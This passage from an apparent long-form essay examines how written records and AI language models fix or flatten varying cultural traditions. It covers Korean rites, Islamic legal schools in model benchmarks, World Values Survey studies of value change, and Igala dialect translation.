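Even so, students who opposed the military-backed government learned the revived dramas in the following decades and used them to draw crowds for protests. They later built on these partly imagined reconstructions by writing new plays with the old movements and themes, and more political dialogue.

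The state could be less tolerant of change. Performers of the drama Gasan Ogwangdae had updated it by adding a Japanese colonial police officer, but when its supporters applied for listing, the character became a Korean policeman from before the occupation.

### Why some records revive and others fossilize

The quality of the record doesn't explain the difference. Eliot's Bible is at least as odd a sample of Wampanoag speech as Dagarti's dictation is of the Bagre. Eliot was a missionary who chose the text to convert people. His translation went through the first two steps, selection and loss of context, about as thoroughly as any record could.

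It matters more whether living people still know other versions when the record comes into use. In 1993 there were no fluent Wampanoag speakers whose usage Eliot's Bible could displace. The pansori singers of the 1970s did know other ways of singing their stories, and they stood to lose them. *Between preservation and change*, a study of Korean performing arts, draws a related contrast between pansori and the village arts of drumming and mask plays. Pansori singers had turned professional as early as the nineteenth century and could adapt to a modern market, so their art was still alive when the state stepped in. Village drumming and mask plays had lost the rural life they belonged to, and people partly reinvented them afterwards.

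The effect of a record also depends on what people may do with it. A family reviving a language soon has to go beyond the record to talk about things the Jesuits didn't write down, such as charging a phone, while a candidate for holder could lose marks for going beyond it. The same archive could serve both purposes, and a revived language could still become fixed later if teachers started failing children for using words that aren't in the old documents.

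Recordings can also protect variety. Without tapes, Goody would have had trouble proving that the Bagre varied so much, and the 1972 book might have remained the only published version. The Korean scholar Seo Yu Seok, whom Yates-Lu discusses, makes another argument for recordings. Some critics complained that the holder after Bak Rokju, and her pupils, no longer sounded like Bak. Seo answers that anyone who wants Bak's exact style can learn it from Bak's recordings. Living singers are then free to sing differently, but only if judges agree that the old sound should be preserved in the archive rather than in live performance.

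### What changes with AI

The early steps look much the same when people learn from an AI system. The developer starts with the version given by whoever happened to speak to Goody in 1949, the setting is again missing, and the answers can reach people who would never have opened an anthropologist's book.

AI has one advantage over Goody's first book, which held one White Bagre and one Black. A model can train on every published version and describe several of them in one answer. Whether it does so by default depends on how much weight it gives each one. A good answer about the Bagre would include what Goody had to tell his friends, that the best-known text is one of many.

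A model can also blend the versions, which is an old problem in anthropology. Goody distinguished a myth that someone recites from a "mythology" that observers piece together from songs, conversations and answers to their questions. He thought piecing one together was dangerous where beliefs vary widely: "One cannot add up the different notions of God" and get one adequate statement. But a user who asks a chatbot what the LoDagaa believe about creation is asking for such a combined statement. The chatbot might take each part of its answer from a source and still give an account that no Speaker ever recited. For example, it might say that God gave the first man his tools, that the beings of the wild taught him to use them, and that he invented the rest.

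A reader of the 1972 book can find out who collected its version and how, and can look for a different one. An answer that blends four recordings without names or dates doesn't give the reader enough information to do this. Developers can fix part of this by having the system cite what it retrieves, but if the source is a composite article, the reader has the same problem with that article.

The last two steps change the most. A book affects a performance only if somebody applies it. In Korea that took a law, a committee and a marking scheme, and the scheme covered only people who wanted to be holders. An AI tutor can tell a student to turn the Chuseok fish round without any of these, and a child practising alone at home has no Speaker there to object.

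Developers can at least change a model much faster than Korea changed its law, which kept the idea of an original form for over fifty years. If bearers point out that an AI tutor is marking a legitimate version as wrong, the developer could correct it in the next update. But the update won't reach people who have already learned from the old model, and some of them will be teaching by then.

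## Which version does a language model give when followers disagree?

The Chuseok fish can point in one of two directions, and a low temperature made the model's more common answer even more common. Many customs have more than two versions, and a low temperature can reduce the rarest version's share of answers even more.

Suppose four versions of a custom, A to D, account for 40, 30, 20 and 10% of what people have written about it, and a model has learned exactly these proportions. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of each version is proportional to the square of its share. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each square by 0.30 gives the new chances.

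| Version | Share of the text | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Answers if the software always picks the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, D loses the most proportionally, falling from one in ten texts to one in thirty answers. At this temperature, a version gains if its share of the texts is above the sum of the squared shares, here 0.30, and loses if it is below. B stays at 30% because its share happens to equal that sum.

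The example rests on assumptions that rarely hold. It treats a version as a single word, but a real answer has many words, and the software picks them one at a time. If half the writers who describe A use one expression and half use another, each expression has only a 20% probability, and software that always picks the most likely expression will give B. The example also assumes that every text counts equally, that the system doesn't search the web first, that an answer names only one version, and that the question contains no hint. For instance, a user who mentions living where D is common may well be told about D.

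### More text, or better ratings

A version's share of the text can differ greatly from its share of the tradition's followers. Islamic law is a good place to look for the effects of this, because its scholars have recorded their disagreements, and attached names to them, for more than a thousand years.

Most Muslims belong to the Sunni branch of Islam, which has four main schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each school (*madhab* in Arabic) has its own rulings and accepts the other three as valid. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of congregational prayer. Muslims pray five times a day, alone or together. The Shafi'i school treats praying together as a communal duty, so once enough people do it, the rest may stay away. The Hanbali school treats it as an individual duty, and the Maliki school only recommends it. A shopkeeper who asks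 a chatbot whether to close up and go to the mosque could get any of these answers, each correct according to one of the schools.

Some schools have more text online than others. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) chose 38 legal works for *IslamicLegalBench*, a test of language models: 10 Hanafi, 8 Maliki, 6 Hanbali, 5 Shafi'i, 7 from two Shia schools (the Twelvers and the Zaydis) and 2 from the small Zahiri school. They explain that people have digitised more of the larger Sunni schools' texts, while some Shia and Zahiri works are hard to find in machine-readable form. They set a minimum for every school so that none was left out, but a developer who gathers text from the web has no such minimum unless someone adds one.

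Post-training can override these proportions. Suppose it triples the weight of version C, so that the weights become 40, 30, 60 and 10. C's share then rises from 20% to 43%, overtaking A. As with the fish, this can happen even if the raters have no opinion about C. Han and colleagues suggest studying this kind of human feedback as a form of cultural selection on AI.

There is some evidence that the amount of text isn't all that matters. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell 20 models about being drawn from one religious identity to another. They tested all 182 possible moves between 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

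Every model responded more favorably to some changes of religion than to the same changes in reverse, and the pattern differed between models. On average, the models favored Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and were least favorable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. The Bahá'í faith is small, so it probably doesn't rank high because it has the most text. The researchers don't call the differences bias, because some religions don't accept converts and a sensible adviser would mention that. They tested finished models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the training text.

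Post-training may also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave psychological tasks to the American model GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5, in English and Chinese, with 100 repetitions per condition. On tasks about emotion, they found that cultural differences were replaced by a relentlessly positive "helpful assistant" persona, with almost no variation. They attribute this to training on human ratings, which is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions from before that training.

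### When models rewrite what other models wrote

Someone who needs a web page about a custom can have a language model rewrite an existing page, and the next person can have a model rewrite the new version. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied such chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed each of 20 human-written texts through a chain of 50 steps, in which each copy of a model received the text written by the previous copy. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

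Texts that started out very different often became more alike. The researchers call the point towards which they move an attractor, a term from the study of human culture. To locate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

end = *I* + *s* × start

As long as *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the text closer to *I* / (1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. The researchers measured difficulty roughly as the years of schooling a reader needs. For example, if *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2 (invented figures), a text that needs 20 years of schooling comes out of the first chain at 12 and the second at 10.4. A text that needs 5 years rises to 9 after one chain. Both are moving towards 10, and the attractor's strength is 0.8.

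Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest when the models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. The first step did not reliably predict the later ones. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first but much more toxic after nine steps.

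These were small or old models, and the researchers did not track which version of anything survived. A chain could keep a guide's length and tone while reversing the direction the Chuseok fish faces. Still, the instructions probably have a similar effect here. A model told to write "something like this" has more room to replace an unusual custom with a typical one than a model asked to rephrase.

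The researchers also compared two of the models before and after post-training. Post-training seemed to strengthen the pull on toxicity but weaken the pull on difficulty. They suggest that it narrows a model's output where people's preferences are strong and uniform, and may loosen it where preferences differ. If so, the range of versions a model gives of a custom would depend a good deal on whether raters agree about it, or think they do.

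Variety can shrink faster when developers train a new model on an older one's output. Perez and colleagues cite several studies in which this sometimes made rare outputs disappear. In the example with four versions, suppose a second model learns only from answers the first gave at temperature 0.5, and then answers at the same temperature. It gives A 72% of the time, B 23%, C 4.5% and D 0.3%. A third model trained the same way on the second's answers gives A 91% of the time, and D about once in 70,000 answers. In practice, developers also train on text written by people, which slows the loss of variety.

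### Eight hundred questions with four right answers

The most direct test of which version a model defaults to is part of IslamicMMLU. Abdelaal and colleagues gave 26 models 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic between December 2025 and March 2026. The questions cover the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved of) and Islamic law. Most have one right answer, but 800 of the law questions have four, one for each Sunni school.

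These questions don't name a school. One asks for the ruling when a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. Under the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options, which differ slightly in wording, it is invalid. A question about congregational prayer in the same format would ask only for "the ruling", and the model would have to choose between communal duty, individual duty and recommendation. The researchers shuffled the options and had the model reply with a single letter. They reasoned that a model with no preference would choose each school's option about 25% of the time.

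The rulings come from *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, a 2,221-page work by 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri that Al-Azhar University in Cairo commissioned. Several OpenAI models extracted 2,163 rulings from it, and GPT-5.1 generated the questions. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar checked a sample of 213 questions on law and approved 207.

The models differed in how often they chose each school. Gemini 3 Flash divided its answers almost evenly among the schools. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and the models that specialise in Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32 to 33% of the time.

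More accurate models also tended to be more balanced. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 93.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest, at 39.8%. The correlation between accuracy and imbalance was −0.53 using the models' ranks and −0.38 using their scores, the latter barely statistically significant. Several of the 26 models are closely related and come from the same company, so they provide weaker evidence than 26 independent models would. Claude Opus 4.5 was one exception to the trend, with an overall accuracy of 86% but clearly uneven choices.

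Because the researchers shuffled the options, a model that always answered "A" would also look perfectly balanced on this test. Gemini 3 Flash obviously doesn't do that when only one option is correct, but it might favor a letter when all four are.

Even a perfectly balanced model would be of limited use to a believer. If a follower of the Maliki school asked it all 800 questions, about 200 answers would be the Maliki ruling and 600 would be another school's, with nothing to tell them apart. Everyone who asked about the guardian would also get the same answer, because the researchers set the temperature to 0. The balance exists only across questions, so a user who asks one question hears only one view, and the model can't answer in this format that the ruling depends on the school.

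### Figures that don't fit together

Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test to decide whether a model's choices were too uneven to be due to chance. For each school, the test takes the difference between the actual and expected number of answers, squares it, and divides by the expected number. Chi-squared is the sum of the four results.

With 800 answers, the expected number is 200 per school. GPT-5.1's 35.6% is about 285 Hanbali answers, which adds 85² / 200, or about 36, to chi-squared. The other 515 answers add the least, about 12, if they divide evenly at about 172 per school. Chi-squared is therefore at least about 48.

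The researchers ran 26 tests, so they used a stricter significance threshold, equivalent to a chi-squared of about 15. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it, with 16.06. But GPT-5.1 should have exceeded it easily. The Arabic models should have too, because choosing one school 32% of the time gives a chi-squared of at least about 21.

Missing answers are an unlikely explanation for this. Chi-squared shrinks with the number of answers, but GPT-5.1 would have had to give a usable letter on fewer than about 250 of the 800 questions, which is hard to believe of a model that got 81.5% of the other law questions right. More likely, one of the reported figures is wrong, or they refer to different sets of answers. The general finding that models differ may well hold after a correction, but the size of any one model's preference is uncertain.

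The explanation for the Arabic models' preference for Hanafi rulings doesn't work either. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that it reflects training data from the Gulf, where they believe the Hanafi school predominates. But the Hanbali school is dominant in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the Maliki school is prominent in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and many Omanis are Ibadi, which is neither Sunni nor Shia. The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. The five Arabic models come from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, so if local text had shaped their preference, they should have favoured Hanbali or Maliki rulings.

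They don't seem to know Hanafi law especially well, either. When the researchers asked about one named school at a time, four of the five Arabic models got their lowest score on the Hanafi questions. (Several general models did too, so those questions may simply be harder.)

The benchmark also depends on a single encyclopedia. As its authors acknowledge, this leaves out minority opinions within a school, regional differences and recent legal reasoning. It also leaves out Shia law. A Maliki scholar whose view isn't in al-Jaziri's book doesn't count as Maliki in this test, which is much the same mistake Goody's friends made with the Bagre.

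### Asking for one school by name

A user can try to avoid the model's default by naming a school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, using 120 questions, mostly about worship, from an encyclopedia of Islamic law published in Kuwait. Models had to write out an answer to each question for each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and English. GPT-4o did best in English, but only 46% of its answers were fully correct, and another 38% were partly correct.

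Abdelaal and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on questions about named schools, which makes it possible to compare the two sets of results.

| School | Atif and colleagues, English: fully correct | Atif and colleagues, Arabic: fully correct | Abdelaal and colleagues, Arabic multiple choice: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 30% | 75.9% |
| Maliki | 37% | 26% | 76.9% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 29% | 78.3% |
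| Hanbali | 49% | 28% | 83.7% |

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi questions because there is more Hanafi material online, such as on IslamQA.org. That would fit the English results and the much smaller gap in Arabic. But the researchers know the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so their answer key may also be better for that school. They write that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not have the same gap, but by their own figures it scored 50% on Hanafi questions and 34% on Maliki ones in English. GPT-4o also helped write the questions and graded all the answers, including its own.

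In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o did worst on Hanafi questions, so calling it a Hanafi model makes little sense. How well it handles a school depends on the language, the reference book and whether it has to write an answer or only recognise one. Newer models do better, at least at recognising the answer. Gemini 3 Flash got 89% of the law questions right in IslamicMMLU.

Even a correct ruling can mislead someone from another school. Atif and colleagues give the example of *wajib*, a word for something a Muslim must do. Most schools use it to mean the same as *fard*, the usual word for a duty, but the Hanafi school treats it as a separate category. If a model copies a sentence containing *wajib* from a Hanafi text into an answer for a Shafi'i user, the ruling could change even though the wording is the same.

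IslamicLegalBench covers more schools and more kinds of law, including contracts, family law and crime. A specialist in Islamic law read the 38 works and wrote 271 questions with answers, which Elmahjub and colleagues turned into 718 test items. Some items are about who wrote a manual or which school it belongs to, and others are about the conditions of a valid contract or the reason behind a ruling. They tested nine models and had another, o3, grade the answers. When the prompt included a few sample answers, GPT-5 did best, with 68% correct, and 21% of its answers contained invented or false material. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 31% correct.

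GPT-5 was better at explaining the reason for a ruling (78%) than at listing its exact conditions (47%). It also scored 47% on questions about whether a writer mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. This pattern is bad for preserving versions, because two schools can easily share a principle but differ over the conditions, and a model that reproduces only the principle will make them sound the same.

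Users can also introduce mistakes. The researchers wrote 51 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that *Badā'i' al-Ṣanā'i'*, a Hanafi work, is a major Maliki one. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86% of these assumptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 8%. With a weak model, a student who attributes a ruling to the wrong school may get a confident explanation of why that school holds it.

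The benchmark covers seven schools but measures little about how models handle disagreement. Elmahjub and colleagues report scores by task type, not by school. Only five of the 718 items belong to the type that involves comparing legal positions in depth, and the published example contrasts Abū Ḥanīfa with Abū Yūsuf, who are both Hanafi. The overall score is an average across 13 task types, so these five items count as much as the 267 about whether a book discusses a topic. GPT-5's overall score rose from 65.4% to 67.7% when it had sample answers to follow, but it would have fallen without two more correct answers among those five items.

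### Chatbots for one religion or branch

Some developers choose one tradition from the start instead of relying on the model's default. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) surveys chatbots for Muslims and the sources they use. WisQu, which serves Shia users, relies on the Quran, hadith and Shia law. The Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates has a chatbot that answers common questions about religious rulings from a fixed, state-backed collection of texts. Ansari Chat, by contrast, can give several scholarly views. It retrieves passages from the Quran and hadith, and its code is public.

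The number of web pages for each version matters much less when a chatbot answers from a fixed collection. Officials or scholars decide what goes in, and a Shia user of WisQu has a fair idea of whose law the answer follows. But a chatbot limited to a collection without version D should never give it, while the general model in the earlier example, at a temperature of 1, would still give it in one answer out of ten. Ahmad also worries that separate chatbots for each branch could deepen divisions, because users would hear only from their own side.

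Ahmad found no information about the sources of two other chatbots, IslamicGPT and Maarifa AI. Ahmad recommends that chatbots label each answer with the school it comes from and tell users when an answer mixes schools.

Citing scripture does not show which school a ruling follows. All four Sunni schools accept the Quran and rely on hadith, yet they disagree about congregational prayer. If a chatbot retrieves only those texts, and the developer does not add the legal works of a particular school, its ruling will probably come from the model's training text, where some schools have far more pages than others.

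## Do language models notice when a society's values change?

Traditions vary between groups, as rulings do between the schools of Islamic law, but they also change over time, so a model can give an outdated answer. For example, the number of Korean households planning to hold the Chuseok rite has dropped sharply, and most writing about the rite predates the drop.

It is hard to test whether models keep up with customs, because few people have counted a custom in the same way for decades. Values are better documented. Since 1981 the World Values Survey, an international research programme, has put many of the same questions to samples of usually 1,000 or more people per country, in rounds it calls waves. One question is about transmission itself, with respondents choosing which qualities, such as obedience, religious faith and independence, children should learn at home.

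### A map with two axes

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used this survey to test Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. It plotted both people's answers and the models' answers on the cultural map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It covers the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion and four of the qualities for children. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. It covers happiness, trust in other people, homosexuality, signing petitions and whether people put economic security and order ahead of having a say. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have stayed in much the same positions relative to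 one another since the early 1980s, but populations that become richer and better educated tend to move towards the secular and self-expression ends.

To place a country on the map, Daryani and colleagues took its average answer to each question, subtracted the average for all respondents and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. For the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, the overall average is 7.67 and the standard deviation is 3.06, so a hypothetical country averaging 4.61 would score one unit towards the secular end. A country's position is the mean of eight such scores on the first axis and of five on the second. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

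The sample was 40 countries with at least three surveys each between 1999 and 2023, or 134 surveys in all. The researchers didn't ask the models for their own opinions. They asked what share of a population would choose each answer, ten times per question, and described the population in three ways:

- "a population of adults", with no country or year
- adults living in a named country
- adults living in a named country in the year of a particular survey

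These prompts allowed two kinds of comparison. Snapshot alignment is how closely a model matches a society's values at one recent date. Change alignment is how closely it matches the direction, size and timing of changes in the society's values.

### How old is the picture?

When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. When the prompt named no country, they were off by 0.49 to 0.62 units, so the models clearly contain some information about each place. They did best on Iran, with an average error of 0.09, and worst on Thailand, with an average error of 0.40. Four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

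| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from latest survey | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Average age of best-fitting survey, relative to the latest | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Countries where the latest survey fits best | 56% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| Share of real change shown, ten countries with a clear direction | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
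| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Daryani and colleagues measured how dated a model's picture of a country was by finding which of the country's surveys came closest to the answer the model gave when no year was specified. For the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, the closest survey was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one.

The best-fitting survey can't be newer than the latest one, so any error in placing a country can only make a model's picture of the world look older. An apparent lag of five or six years therefore doesn't mean that the picture is simply that old. A program that picked one of each country's surveys at random would be 1.19 waves behind on average. Claude was 0.97 waves behind, which is within the margin of error of a random pick, while Gemini and Qwen were about 0.7 behind.

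The direction of the errors doesn't fit a simple delay either. Most of these countries moved towards the secular and self-expression ends, so an outdated model should place them too far back on both axes. Claude, Gemini and GPT did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end. But Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them further towards self-expression than the surveys did.

Averaged across countries, every model came closest to the latest survey wave, and the fit got worse with each older one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) had also found the closest match with contemporary opinion, using 75 questions from the fifth to seventh waves. The models therefore reflect fairly recent opinion on average but are unreliable for any one country.

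### Half the change

The evidence on change is stronger. Daryani and colleagues compared each country's movement between its first and last surveys with the movement between the model's answers for the same years. The model usually got the general direction right. The two movements were less than 90 degrees apart for 83 to 92% of the countries that had moved.

The models made the change too small, however. In the ten countries that had moved in a fairly straight line, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, they typically showed 45 to 68% of the real change. In the four countries that had barely moved, all four models showed more change than the surveys did. (Four countries are too few to prove much.)

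A model could get the general direction right by showing every society gradually becoming more secular and self-expressive. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of a model's steps with the country's real step over the same years, scoring the match from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. They then shuffled the model's steps among the periods and scored them again. If the model's steps reflect when the country changed, shuffling should lower the score.

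Gemini's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Claude's fell by less, a drop that was only just statistically significant. GPT's drop was significant only among the 14 countries with four surveys. Qwen's score stayed at 0.26, although Qwen had moved the countries with a clear direction further than any other model had. Qwen seems to have applied the worldwide trend with little information about when each country changed.

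Countries whose values reversed direction are a harder test, because extending the earlier trend gives the wrong answer. The sample included six: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance on either side of the turn. Four of the 24 attempts passed.

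Claude's answers captured a reversal in Zimbabwe's values but missed most of its size. Between the 2001 and 2012 surveys, the country's position on the map moved one way, and by the 2020 survey it had turned by 146 degrees and moved back. The two steps add up to 0.49 units, more than the distance from the average country to the centre of the map. The position based on Claude's answers turned by 150 degrees at 2012, but its steps added up to only 0.09 units. The positions from the other three models moved about as little and didn't turn sharply. Anyone relying on these answers would conclude that Zimbabwean values had hardly changed in two decades.

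Japan is almost the opposite case. Claude reproduced Japan's reversal well, covering 79% of the distance, but misjudged the country's latest position by 0.47 units, the largest error of the four models. Gemini came closest to the latest position but failed the reversal test. Gemini would therefore rank above Claude on a snapshot test of Japan and below it on a test of change.

Even the successes may be partly luck. Seven of the 24 attempts produced a sharp enough turn, but about eight would have if the direction of each step had been random. The paper doesn't report how many sharp turns there were for countries that kept going straight, so it's unclear whether the models turn mainly where they should.

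### Does it help to name the year?

A user who wants current values might add "in 2026" to the question. In Daryani and colleagues' test, naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt changed the average error by less than 0.01 units. That is weak evidence by itself, because a prompt with no year already suggests the present.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) also tested older years. It used 10,360 pairs of results from two international surveys covering 72 countries, with each pair giving answers to the same question in the same country at two dates. In France, for instance, 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that the environment was getting too much attention compared with prices and jobs, but only 17.4% agreed in 2020. Six models, including GPT-5.4, had to estimate the spread of answers for each year.

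Where opinion had shifted between the two survey years, a model's estimates for both years were closer to the same survey in 80 to 87% of pairs. Naming the year in the prompt improved 20 to 44% of the estimates and made a similar share worse, compared with leaving it out. It helped most when the prompt named the older year and opinion had since changed a lot. Naming the newer year hardly helped, so adding "in 2026" to a prompt probably won't help much.

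The undated answers matched the newest survey best in only 46 to 48% of cases. Chance explains part of this, as it does part of the lag in years, because a random pick would land on the newest survey half the time with two surveys and a fifth of the time with five.

Saha and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely by topic. For big shifts, the models got the direction right in 82 to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. Shifts in views on family life may be easier to predict because they have more often followed the general trend. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, a change that a model predicting steady liberalisation would miss.

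If people judge what is normal by answers that understate how much values are changing, those answers could slow the change and, in an extreme case, contribute to lock-in, where one set of values becomes very hard to change. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

### Is this culture?

All of this assumes that a national survey can measure a culture. In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) argues that such tests often define culture too narrowly, reducing it to a fixed set of dimensions. Softmax is the function that turns a model's raw scores for possible next words into probabilities. Mwesigwa uses "softmaxing" to describe how AI systems average rich differences into generic expressions, and argues that many evaluations flatten culture in a similar way.

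Mwesigwa wants researchers to begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?". The "when" refers mainly to the situations and relationships in which a cultural value or practice comes to matter, not to dates. The student with the Chuseok fish is Korean all year, but the custom matters on one morning, in front of relatives who may object. A survey question about the importance of God would reveal little about that morning, and a family that lays the table every year could easily answer "not at all important".

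The objection is right about what the map leaves out. Daryani and colleagues write that two dimensions simplify culture, which also includes practices, identities and institutions. A national average also hides disagreement within a tradition. If the young became more secular and the old more religious by the same amount, the country would not move on the map, and a model that showed no change would be scored as correct.

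The survey data also have gaps. Zimbabwe's first two surveys are eleven years apart, so its values could have changed direction at any time in between, or more than once. Nine countries lacked usable answers to some questions, often the sensitive ones. Egypt's position, for example, omits questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, which are among the subjects where a model is most likely to repeat a stereotype. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

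These measures are still worth using, mainly because failures are informative. A model that misses four-fifths of Zimbabwe's movement on questions as well documented as trust and religion probably won't do better on customs that nobody has surveyed. Matching the map is weaker evidence, because a model could do so without having learned anything about how people celebrate a harvest. Surveys also provide answers to the same question from the same population at known dates, which richer descriptions of a culture rarely do. Mwesigwa accepts that such methods have produced useful insights, and the paper offers no test that researchers could run instead.

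### Training a model to expect change

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tried to teach models how values change. They divided survey respondents in China and the United States into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, and took each group's most common answer to each question. They then fine-tuned five small models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples, in this case from the survey's fifth and sixth waves. In the prompt, they gave the models each group's answers from the sixth wave and had them predict its answers in the seventh, from 2017 and 2018.

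In the fuller version of the method, the prompt also described recent events. The researchers collected 1,107 events for China and 595 for the United States, and software picked the three that best matched the kind of value in the question. A language model then wrote a short note on how these events might have affected the answers.

On the Chinese data, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 46% to 77% on questions used in its training and from 46% to 80% on questions that weren't. The best scores on the training questions were 82% for China (Qwen3-14B) and 80% for the United States (GLM4-9B).

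It is unclear how much of this comes from predicting change. The prompt contains the group's previous answer, and a group's most common answer often stays the same when opinion shifts. "Very bad" was still the most common answer on army rule in Bangladesh after its share fell by 31 percentage points. In Saha and colleagues' national data, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs where opinion had shifted and 91.5% of those where it hadn't, or about 74% of all pairs. The two datasets and scoring methods differ, but a program that repeated the old answer might score nearly as well as the fine-tuned models. Pi and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a program.

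Some of the groups are also tiny. The American group with the largest change in values was young women with medium education and high income. It had 7 respondents in the sixth wave and 18 in the seventh, so two or three people could have changed its most common answer.

### Newer text or a web search

Training on newer text would only partly help. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested models on questions whose answers change from year to year. LLaMA 2, an early open model from Meta, was trained on text up to 2022 but mostly gave answers that were correct around 2019. This is probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the most recent years are thinly covered. Fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2022 improved its performance for that year by up to 62%, even when the question didn't mention a date. That suggests developers can correct some of the lag after the main training.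 However, the questions were about facts, and it's uncertain whether values work the same way.

For values, there is also little new survey data to train on. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey closed in April 2024, when its organisers added results for India from 2023, according to European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, but Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *TRACKING THE PULSE OF THE PEOPLE* now gives the end of 2028. Until then, even a model that matched the latest survey perfectly would be several years out of date for most countries.

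Retrieval looks more promising because it can supply dated evidence. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by giving models five real survey results from a country before asking about others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score for China was 0.836 when they only told the models to answer as a Chinese person, and 0.860 when they gave the examples. For Germany, the examples made no real difference in English but helped when the whole prompt was in German.

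Pi and colleagues' results also support this. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 51% on the Chinese questions, 64% when the prompt included the group's previous answer, and 74% when it also included the notes on events. But a search that returns the wrong documents can be worse than no search. Qwen3-14B scored 67% with no events and 72% with three well-chosen ones, while three random events appear to have cut its score to 50%. (The paper doesn't name the model in the random test, but the other scores match.)

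A chatbot that found the 2026 newspaper report on Chuseok could tell the student how few households still planned to hold the rite and how many had simplified the table. But the student asked which way the fish should point, and a search for that will more likely find the guide with five full rows. Nothing in the guide would prompt the chatbot to mention how many families have stopped laying all five rows.

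## What does AI translation do to small languages and their dialects?

The Chuseok guide was at least in Korean, which has a huge amount of text online. Someone who searches in a small language may find nothing, or a page machine-translated from English. Developers face the same shortage, and the little text they find often comes from one dialect and one kind of writer.

About two million people in Nigeria speak Igala. For *Dialect Matters*, Etuh and Jiya (2026) collected 1,137 Igala sentences with English translations from native speakers in several regions. The collection includes 25 forms of "Good morning", including *Wola odudu*, *Ola odudu* and *Wolodudu*, and more than 60 of "Bring water". A translation system has to print one form of each phrase. Some of the forms differ in sound or vocabulary, and others perhaps only in spacing.

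### How a translator settles on one form

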